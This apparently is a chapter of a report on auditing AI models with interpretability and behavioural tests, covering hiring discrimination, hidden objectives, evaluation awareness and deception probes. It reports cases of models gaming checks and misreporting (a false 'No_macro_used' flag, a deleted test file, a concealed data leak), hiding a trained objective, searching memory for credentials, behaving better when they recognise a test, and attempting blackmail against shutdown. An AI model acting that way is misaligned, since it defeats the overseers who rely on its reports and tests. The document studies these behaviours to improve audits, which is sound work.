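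An assessor therefore can't assume that an explanation of one hiring model applies to another with the same scores, or to the same model after retraining. In one of the GPT-2-type models, the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

He and colleagues also constructed a case in which behaviour provides no evidence about the mechanism. One network has loops and the other is a simple chain, but both respond to their inputs with exactly the same probabilities after a set delay, so no number of tests of these responses alone could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. But partial access may not be enough. When one unit of a similar network went unrecorded, networks with different internal organisation produced identical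 recordings, so further trials of the same kind could not separate them.

### What it costs to certify a claim

An assessor has to judge claims like these from a limited number of runs. Take the claim that some set of at most three units switches the output more than 90% of the time. Let $\tau$ be the threshold, $\tau + \Delta$ the true success rate of the best set, and $\alpha$ the risk of certifying a false claim that we are willing to accept. He and colleagues prove that a test that is sure to certify a true claim needs, on average, at least

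$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D \approx \frac{\Delta^2}{2\tau(1-\tau)}$$

interventions. $D$ is the average amount of information that one intervention provides for telling the true rate from the threshold. Because it depends on the square of the gap $\Delta$, halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive to certify.

Suppose the threshold is 90%, the best set succeeds 91% of the time, and we accept a 5% risk of error. Then $D$ is about $0.01^2/0.18 = 0.00056$ and $\ln 20$ is about 3, so the minimum number of interventions, $N$, is about 5,400. The exact formula gives 5,230. The table compares the minimum with the median number that He and colleagues' test needed in simulated audits of one of their small networks.

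| Success rate of the best set | Gap to the threshold | Minimum | Needed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |

The number of interventions needed to certify a claim therefore depends little on how interesting or surprising the claim is. In two of the GPT-2-type models, two heads suffice at the 90% threshold. Certifying this same claim took a median of 391 interventions in the model whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and 72,728 in the model whose best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time.

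Researchers more often estimate each set's success rate from a batch of prompts and report any set that exceeds the threshold. When a set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this approach accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts per set and 16% of the time with 2,000. Researchers who try many sets are likely to find one whose estimated success rate is higher than its true rate.

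An assessor can avoid some of this by asking auditors to state the claim, the threshold and the expected cost in advance. He and colleagues did so for seven openly available language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the cost fell within the predicted range for 89% of these.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Each of those 220 claims is that some small set of heads is enough. The auditors can prove such a claim by finding one set that works. To prove that no smaller set is enough, they have to rule out every smaller set, and the total work is the sum of the work for each one.

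The difference was large for Qwen2.5 3B, an open model that He and colleagues tested on naming the capitals of countries. Certifying that three heads are enough to switch the answer took 100 interventions. Ruling out each head on its own took 1,152, and ruling out all 165,600 pairs took 331,456, or about two per pair, because nearly all pairs fail immediately. But the model's 576 heads form about 32 million sets of three and 4.5 billion sets of four, so this method would soon become impractical for slightly broader claims.

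The claim about pairs is also very narrow, since it concerns attention heads at the last token, on one task, with a threshold of 90%. The claim that the hiring model does not use race covers neurons as well as heads, directions spread across many of them, every kind of CV, and influences far too weak to change 90% of the scores. No one can list all these candidates, so no one can rule them out one at a time.

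Of the four kinds of claim that an ethical assessment may rest on, a claim of absence therefore needs by far the most complete explanation. A partial explanation can show that something is present. For instance, He and colleagues needed at most 200 runs in each of five models to certify that removing a single direction stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. They did not have to explain how the models recognise such requests.

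If auditors can't cover everything, they can still measure how often their search finds what it is looking for. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the hiring model uses race. The auditors' method detects such use 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%.$$

If the method detects 30% of cases, the same result lowers the chance only to 7.2%. A clean report therefore means little without a known detection rate. Researchers can measure this rate by training models to use race in known ways and counting how many the auditors catch. The rate may be lower for a model that learned to use race on its own, because its mechanism may not resemble the planted ones.

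### How much understanding is attainable

Researchers disagree about whether internal methods will ever be reliable enough to support claims that a model lacks a given property. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the most ambitious public goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). According to ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI*, he wants Anthropic to be able to detect most problems in its models by 2027.

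Amodei's best argument is that looking inside a model may be the only way to catch deception. Training could give a model both the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power, and such a model might behave well whenever anyone was watching. The pair of networks in He et al. supports this in principle, since one internal recording settled a question that no test of the networks' responses could. Amodei's goal is also more modest than understanding a whole model, because a method could detect most problems while leaving much of the computation unexplained.

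Time is a problem for this position. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's estimate that it will take 5 to 10 years for developers to reliably understand their models' internals, and contrasts this with forecasts of human-level systems as early as 2027. Anthropic has since published the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders. Both are good at suggesting what to investigate, but they miss or misrepresent too much to be reliable for detection.

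In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues against the view, which he once held, that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards. He thinks people see interpretability as the only reliable approach because they hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability and tests that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

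Combining safeguards in this way helps most if they fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each catch 70% of problems together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If both fail on the same models, they may miss nearly 30%, so an auditor should choose methods with different weaknesses. For example, a probe trained on a model's own written confessions would add little to reading those confessions.

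Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in the same practical direction. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, it gave them lower priority, and it now judges its methods mainly by whether they help with specific tasks and less by how much of a model they explain. This makes progress easier to measure, but success on chosen tasks provides little evidence about problems that nobody has thought to test for.

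Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise a more basic doubt in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They think that mechanisms are the wrong level for studying such complex systems, and that research should start from patterns spread across the whole network. A weather forecaster, for example, can predict a storm from pressure and temperature without following any single molecule, and a complete account of the molecules would be too long to help. Lillicrap and Kording similarly argue that trained networks may have no compact description.

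Work at this higher level has had mixed results since then. Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens often changed a model's answers as intended, without anyone tracing a circuit. But truth probes, which also read patterns across many neurons, generalized poorly to sycophantic lying. Research on small parts has continued, including the return to single neurons in 2026. A higher level of description may leave auditors fewer candidates to check, but they would still need to know how often a concept affects the output through a pattern they haven't found.

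## Assessing whether a model discriminates

Suppose the employer asks the assessor whether its hiring model discriminates against women. The assessor has to decide what counts as discrimination before running any test, because a model can discriminate under one common definition but not under another.

### Two definitions of fairness

Equal treatment requires a model to make the same decision about an applicant if only the name changes, while equal selection rates require it to pick the same share of each group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the model ignores names and recommends an interview for anyone with five years of unbroken experience. If 40 of the men and 30 of the women have that experience, the model satisfies equal treatment but not equal selection rates.

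Now suppose the model requires only four years of unbroken experience from women, and 40 of them have it. The selection rates are equal, but ten of these women would not get interviews if they applied under a man's name. The definitions conflict because long unbroken experience is more common among the men. Facts about the model's activations cannot determine which definition to use.

Most research on hiring models uses equal treatment as its standard. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, for example, Nguyen and Tan (2025) expect a model to make the same decision for equally qualified applicants of every race. Such research provides little information about selection rates, which the assessor has to measure on the employer's real applicants.

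Equal treatment also needs a measure. The usual one is the gap

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{N}\times 100,$$

where $N$ is the number of CVs tested under two names, $b$ counts those accepted only under the first name, and $c$ those accepted only under the second. If $b$ and $c$ are both 50 out of 1,000, the gap is zero although the name decided 10% of the cases. Nguyen and Tan avoid this by giving each profile names from four racial groups and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions. Their bias score is the average over all profiles, times 100. A profile accepted under two groups' names and rejected under the other two contributes 50, and one that always gets the same decision contributes 0.

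### What name swaps have found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job adverts. The candidates in each pair were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different decisions, gives

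$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186,$$

and chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. For comparison, an earlier field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US firms found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

The 13 newer models had either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of those tested for gender favoured women. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap, the name changed the decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15%.

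Gao, Jiang and Yan think changes in how developers train assistants may explain the reversal. But only one of the models they tested predates the reversal, and they did not look inside any of them. Not all models show the reversal. Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, admitted 62% of university applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

### Adding realistic details

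In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked whether a model that passes a simple name-swap test stays fair under more realistic conditions. They varied the names on 111 real CVs from information technology to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. Two also ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, so a gap in either direction violated them.

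The instructions seemed to work in the simple version of the test, where gaps were about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a company such as Meta or General Motors, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all models and conditions, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity-related passages from Meta's description made little difference.

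The effects were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the racial gap in the Meta condition disappeared. It returned when the models were also instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in them. In a separate test of Claude 4 Sonnet with longer reasoning, changing the name flipped the decision on 63 CVs, and the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The model accepted one CV under the name Tamika Williams, calling the candidate's government experience transferable. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, and one reason it gave was that the experience was mainly in government.

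Later work supports the finding that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format. All five favoured women, and an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Deleting the name removed nearly all the effect.

### Removing the race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside four models with openly available weights. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they computed the difference between the average activations for White and Black people at each layer, and scaled it by how much each number normally varies. They did the same for men and women. As the model read a CV, they changed every activation $v$ to

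$$v' = v - \sum_{d}\big(v\cdot u_d - b_d\big)\,u_d,$$

where $u_d$ is the direction for race or gender, with length 1, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups along it. Setting the value to zero instead had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The gaps fell below 1 point in most conditions and never exceeded 2.5 points. The table shows what else changed. The exam is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic condition.

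| Model | Exam score before and after | Candidates accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma 3 12B. If its race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, and the intervention had raised every group to the rate of the most favoured one, acceptance would have risen by 12 points (half of each gap). It rose by 13.5. The intervention probably also made the model less strict, so an assessor should check whether the additional candidates are qualified.

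These results cover one occupation, two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to the model's activations.

### When removal fails

Nguyen and Tan had less success with two smaller models. They used a search like the one for rotations in the previous section to find the part of Gemma 2B's activations that encoded race. This part was 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, far more than the single direction per layer that Karvonen and Marks edited. Replacing it with its average over all applicants reduced the bias score for university admissions from 13.5 to 5.8, and deleting it instead reduced the score to 2.6.

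In the hiring task, deleting the race dimensions made the model reject everyone, which produced a perfect bias score of 0. Deleting 500 random dimensions produced the same score. A lower bias score therefore means little without the acceptance rate.

The averaging method also failed when the researchers presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a sentence. The bias score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but mainly because average acceptance dropped from 41% to 4%. The race dimensions from admissions did transfer to hiring, where averaging reduced the score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised acceptance by about 4 percentage points. The two studies differ in model size, how they found the directions and where they intervened, so it isn't clear why one method generalised better.

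Even a successful edit can leave the concept readable in the model's activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports experiments that converted activations in Llama 2 7B from one gender to the other. Before any edit, newly trained probes recovered the original gender in 78.1% of cases. After conversion by three existing methods, they recovered it in 89.1% to 99.3% of cases, although the model now usually preferred words for the new gender. Presumably the edits left traces of their own, since they differ by gender. The paper's non-linear method reduced recovery to 63.3%, but probes also recovered the person's profession less often (49.5% instead of 56.2%).

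Karvonen and Marks aim to stop race and gender from affecting the model's decision, without claiming to erase all its knowledge of them. The assessor can check this by swapping names. But a later layer, or a model retrained after the edit, could still use whatever knowledge remains.

### Postcodes, colleges and career gaps

A name-swap test can't detect discrimination through information that stays the same when the name changes. Suppose 80 of 100 White applicants but only 30 of 100 Black applicants live in one postcode, and the model adds one point to the score of everyone who lives there. White applicants gain 0.8 points on average and Black applicants gain 0.3, but swapping the names doesn't change any scores.

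The assessor can vary such stand-ins directly. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) describes an audit that holds experience and skills fixed while varying the standing of the applicant's university and city, hobbies that suggest social class, and career gaps explained by family, health or a layoff. In Ana's case, the assessor could change only the reason for her career gap, from family to a layoff, and compare the model's responses.

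This kind of test shows that the postcode matters, but not whether the model infers race from it, which internal evidence can help establish. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and removing the directions found from other texts greatly reduced the gap. This suggests that the college affected the models' decisions partly by signalling race, though the directions may also have carried information about class or prestige. Deleting names had worked for the Japanese CVs, but it did not prevent the bias here.

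If the model prefers a postcode without inferring race from it, removing the race direction may have no effect. The employer would then have to remove the postcode or show that the job requires it. The same applies to the rule about unbroken experience, which would still select 40% of the men and 30% of the women.

### Differences inside a model whose decisions look fair

Two studies from 2026 report models that pass a name-swap test but still represent applicants differently by group. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed an "expertise" direction as the average activation for sentences from experts minus the average for sentences from self-described novices. In a hiring task, steering Gemma 2 2B along this direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Hiring rates did not differ significantly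 by race or gender, but Fuentes and Mueller report that expertise scores did.

The evidence for these internal differences is mixed. For a related task, the text describes racial differences in the scores, but a figure caption reports no significant differences by race or gender. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so a lower score is not necessarily a disadvantage. That model also accepted 95.3% of candidates, which leaves little room for a gap in hiring rates.

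In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, and its confidence did not differ between the two groups. They then took the average difference between the activations for Black and White names and added multiples of it to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with White names. Adding 40 times the difference in certain middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering approved applications with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect.

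They conclude that the model keeps information about race that could affect decisions, and that output tests are therefore insufficient. But changing the name normally shifted the activations by only about 1% of their size, while the strongest intervention shifted them by about 40%, creating a state that a change of name would never produce. The control interventions used differences between names from the same racial group and flipped far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same factor changed the activations less. Random vectors of equal length would be a better control. Sparse autoencoders found no feature for race in this model.

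A small internal difference could still matter for borderline applicants, and a selective job has more of them. This might be why gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks told models to accept only the top 10%. The assessor can test this directly by swapping the names on borderline CVs.

So far, internal evidence has helped more with explaining and reducing discrimination than with finding it. More realistic name-swap tests revealed the large gaps without access to activations. Karvonen and Marks tried to predict from sparse autoencoder features which models would become biased. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. They could not consistently predict which instructions would fail.

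### When a model should use the attribute

In some tasks, a model should take gender into account. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin is below 130 grams per litre in men and 120 in women who are not pregnant. A medical model that treated everyone as halfway between male and female might use 125 for all patients, and would then miss anaemia in a man at 127 and wrongly diagnose it in a woman at 122. For such tasks, the assessor should compare error rates for men and women, and check that gender affects only the judgements for which there is a medical reason. Requiring the same answer when only the patient's gender changes would be the wrong test.

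Such reasons can be disputed. A widely used formula for estimating kidney function once gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their treatment. In 2021, a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a version without race. A probe or an intervention could show that a medical model had learned the old adjustment for race, but not whether the adjustment was justified.

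### What the assessor can write

Suppose the assessor runs 2,000 of last year's CVs through the hiring model with the employer's prompt, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. In 60 cases only the man gets an interview, and in 20 only the woman does. The assessor can report that, for this model version, prompt and set of CVs, using a woman's name instead of a man's lowered the interview rate by 2 percentage points and that the name changed the decision for 4% of CVs. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 19, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

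If the split had been 40 and 40, the assessor could report that the average gap was zero, with a margin of about 0.9 points either way, and that the name still changed 4% of decisions. Saying "the model does not discriminate" would overstate the result, because the test did not cover stand-ins, selection rates or other prompts.

If removing the gender direction shrinks the original gap, the report should give the new gap and the changes in the overall interview rate and in how accurately the model identifies good accountants. It should not state that the model no longer represents or uses gender. If the only evidence about gender comes from a probe or strong steering, the assessor may write that the model represents gender and that artificially changing this representation can alter its decisions, but not that the model has treated any applicant unfairly.

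## Assessing whether a model hides aims or changes its conduct under test

Suppose the company that sells the hiring model also sells a CV-writing assistant. It could have trained the hiring model to favour CVs written with that assistant and to give other reasons when asked. The assessor needs to know how often auditors find such an aim when a model has one, and researchers can measure that only on models whose aim they already know.

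### A hidden objective for auditors to find

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of researchers to find it. The objective concerned reward models, the networks that score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why.

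A user would notice only odd habits that seemed unrelated. The auditors had to find what connected them, which was that the model did whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found this objective, but a fourth team that could only converse with the model did not.

When AI agents later repeated the audit with a sparse autoencoder, they succeeded only when the autoencoder's training text included the documents about the fictitious study. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly to search for incriminating documents. An assessor who works for an employer will rarely have a vendor's training data, and an aim that emerged by accident may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

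Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in prose, could reveal the objective without the training data. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the objective in 12–15% of runs with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found activation descriptions that identified this as a known reward-model bias.

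If each run succeeds 13% of the time and the runs are independent, 20 runs will include at least one success 94% of the time. But only two or three of the 20 reports would be right on average, and the assessor would have to recognise them.

Some choices in the experiment also favoured the autoencoder. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located the model's concept of reward-model bias. Versions trained at a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned reward models, and an assessor wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations. The change was reasonable because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it helped the method they were testing.

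In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into lists of words, also revealed traces of the objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words as the model began its answers, even on prompts unrelated to the objective, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a model without the objective. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

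### Why detection rates vary

*AuditBench* (2026) covers a wider range of cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. AI agents did best with tools that only prompt the model in a structured way and examine its answers. The benchmark also revealed a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool could produce accurate hints that the agent failed to use. An interpretability tool may therefore work well and still not improve an audit.

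The two experiments used different models and different agents, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the success of natural language autoencoders. How a model acquired its hidden behaviour may also matter. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models with planted biases in clinical tasks. The more readily a model talked about its bias, the more often an agent found it through conversation alone (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match).

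A method's detection rate, which an assessor needs to know to interpret a clean report, therefore depends on the model being tested. If the vendor trained its model never to mention the CV-writing assistant, a detection rate measured on models that disclose more readily would be too high.

### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural evidence is useful only if the model behaves during a test as it does in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness can break this assumption. Suppose the hiring model lowers women's interview rate by 5 percentage points in ordinary use, but treats men and women equally whenever it represents that it is being tested. If it represents this in 80% of test runs, a name-swap test will find an average gap of 1 point. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5 points.

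Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not state in its reasoning. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description of the activation at each one, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness by this measure. On seven of those ten, the model never stated any suspicion.

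The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. It was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

No one can directly observe whether the model takes a situation to be a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should:

- **Real use.** Awareness was more common in tests than in ordinary use. Only 2 of 50 programming transcripts from inside Anthropic counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
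- **Steering.** The researchers computed a direction from prompts which stated that the model was being tested. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
- **Realism.** They rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

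These checks show that the measure isn't random. They are weaker evidence that it detects a belief about being tested, because the model might represent only that a text resembles a benchmark. The model that writes the descriptions could also recognise a benchmark on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than when researchers ask the model a follow-up question, because the describing model receives a single activation rather than the whole conversation.

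The percentages are useful only for comparison. If a description wrongly mentioned a test once in 1,000 tokens, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly said it suspected a test.

Anthropic made similar measurements for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and published them in its system card, the report a developer issues about a model's abilities and safety tests. It removed audit scenarios that mentioned evaluation. In the remaining scenarios, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being evaluated, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In internal programming sessions, 7 of about 2,700 turns showed such awareness. A probe for evaluation awareness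 agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so at least one of the two methods makes many mistakes.

### Reasoning about a grader

A model may also represent how someone will score its work. During training, Mythos Preview received a task with instructions not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The variable had no function in the script. Descriptions of the activations at that point called the variable a trick to get past automatic checks, although the model's text never mentioned a grader.

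Anyone who read the script could see that the label was false. The activations add evidence about the label's purpose, but Anthropic did not test whether the representation of a grader affected what the model wrote.

In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens. Sparse autoencoder features indicated rule-breaking but not a grader. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for a grader. That is plausible, but it leaves the descriptions without independent support.

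Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such representations affect a model's behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and, in some trials, included a line of code in its instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers then steered the model with an edited description, as they had when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse". They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation at the end of that line, and the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. The result suggests that the model was using a representation of what would earn the reward.

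But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and on details of how the researchers ran the model, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A model might also reasonably treat a reward in its instructions as a sign of what the operator wants. The experiment therefore shows that an unstated reward can influence an answer, but not that Opus 4.6 usually puts satisfying graders ahead of users' interests.

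### Blackmail without signs of a test

Gurnee and colleagues examined whether recognising a test improves a model's conduct. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it manages emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

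In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial situations, including "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", and ran the scenario another 180 times. The model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of these runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of them (7%).

Zero attempts in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports the claim that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the scenario as artificial. An assessor should therefore not treat the original 0% as evidence of what the model would do if it believed the threat was real.

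The 7% rate is not the probability that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in ordinary use, because the scenario combines a threat with a ready means of blackmail, which few real situations do, and the 180 runs used only six versions of it. Removing 28 directions may also have disturbed the model in other ways, which a control that removes unrelated directions could reveal. In the other 93% of runs, the model did not attempt blackmail even after the removal, and it usually declined on ethical grounds.

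Anthropic included such a control in a similar experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. It suppressed directions for evaluation awareness and, separately, directions from unrelated contrasts such as a train arriving or leaving. Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased misconduct, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, but had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation.

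The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody knows how much of the model's awareness this removed. If most of it remained, the model could behave considerably worse without any.

An assessor with access to the hiring model's activations could use the same method by repeating the name-swap test, first while suppressing evaluation awareness and then while suppressing unrelated directions of the same size. If the gender gap widened only in the first case, the original test probably understated it. An assessor without access can still make the test more realistic by using last year's CVs and the employer's exact prompt.

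### Representations of emotions

Other representations that do not concern right and wrong can affect a model's conduct. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word, each about a character who felt that emotion. They then computed one direction per emotion from the model's activations on these stories.

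Strengthening the "desperate" pattern or weakening the "calm" pattern made the model more likely to attempt blackmail and to reward hack, which means getting a high score by cheating on a task. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything.

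An auditor can't simply treat "calm" as a sign of good conduct, because strengthening it also made the model more sycophantic, as did strengthening "happy" or "loving". When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unmodified model politely disagreed, but the model steered towards "loving" encouraged the belief. Steering away from these emotions reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher.

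In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" increased destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia reduced them, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. Similar emotions can therefore have opposite effects on different kinds of misconduct. Still, an assessor could use these results to choose conditions to test without looking at activations. For example, they could add to the hiring prompt that the recruiter will lose her job unless the shortlist is ready in an hour, and check whether the scores change.

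### Features for unsafe actions

Even a feature that seems to represent misconduct directly can have complicated effects. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign a code change, so it searched the computer's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

Anthropic found that strengthening this feature reduced the search because the model refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model tried ordinary methods without considering the search. In some other situations, moderate strengthening increased misconduct, and only greater strengthening led to refusals. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the unsafe action and disapproval of it.

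According to Astral Codex Ten, blocking features of this kind made the model more aggressive, but the published experiment on the credential search found the opposite. Either way, an auditor can't tell from an active "unsafe" feature whether the model is about to do something dangerous or to refuse.

Features can be more informative when an auditor examines the order in which they activate. In another session, an early version of the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion.

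No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic concludes that the access was accidental but the concealment was deliberate. The model's written reasoning already showed the concealment, so the features mainly help support the conclusion that the access was accidental. That conclusion is less certain, because the autoencoder may lack the relevant features, but it matters for an ethical assessment, since a mistake and a deliberate breach call for different responses.

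### Deception probes and false alarms

An auditor could train one probe to detect deception instead of reading many features. *The Truth Was Never Gone* summarises mixed results for such probes. Early probes, trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. Later researchers found average AUROCs of about 0.37, worse than guessing, both for models given further reinforcement learning and for models prompted to deceive.

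One possible explanation is that these probes never learned to detect truth. If a model follows instructions to answer truthfully in every training example, the true answer is always the instructed answer, so a probe can't learn to distinguish the two. When the instructions call for a lie, the instructed answer is false. The labels are then reversed, so a probe that scores 0.37 at detecting truth scores 0.63 at detecting the instructed answer.

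More varied training helps with some of these failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that ordinary probes failed when the writing style changed. Probes trained on several styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles not included in their training, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights.

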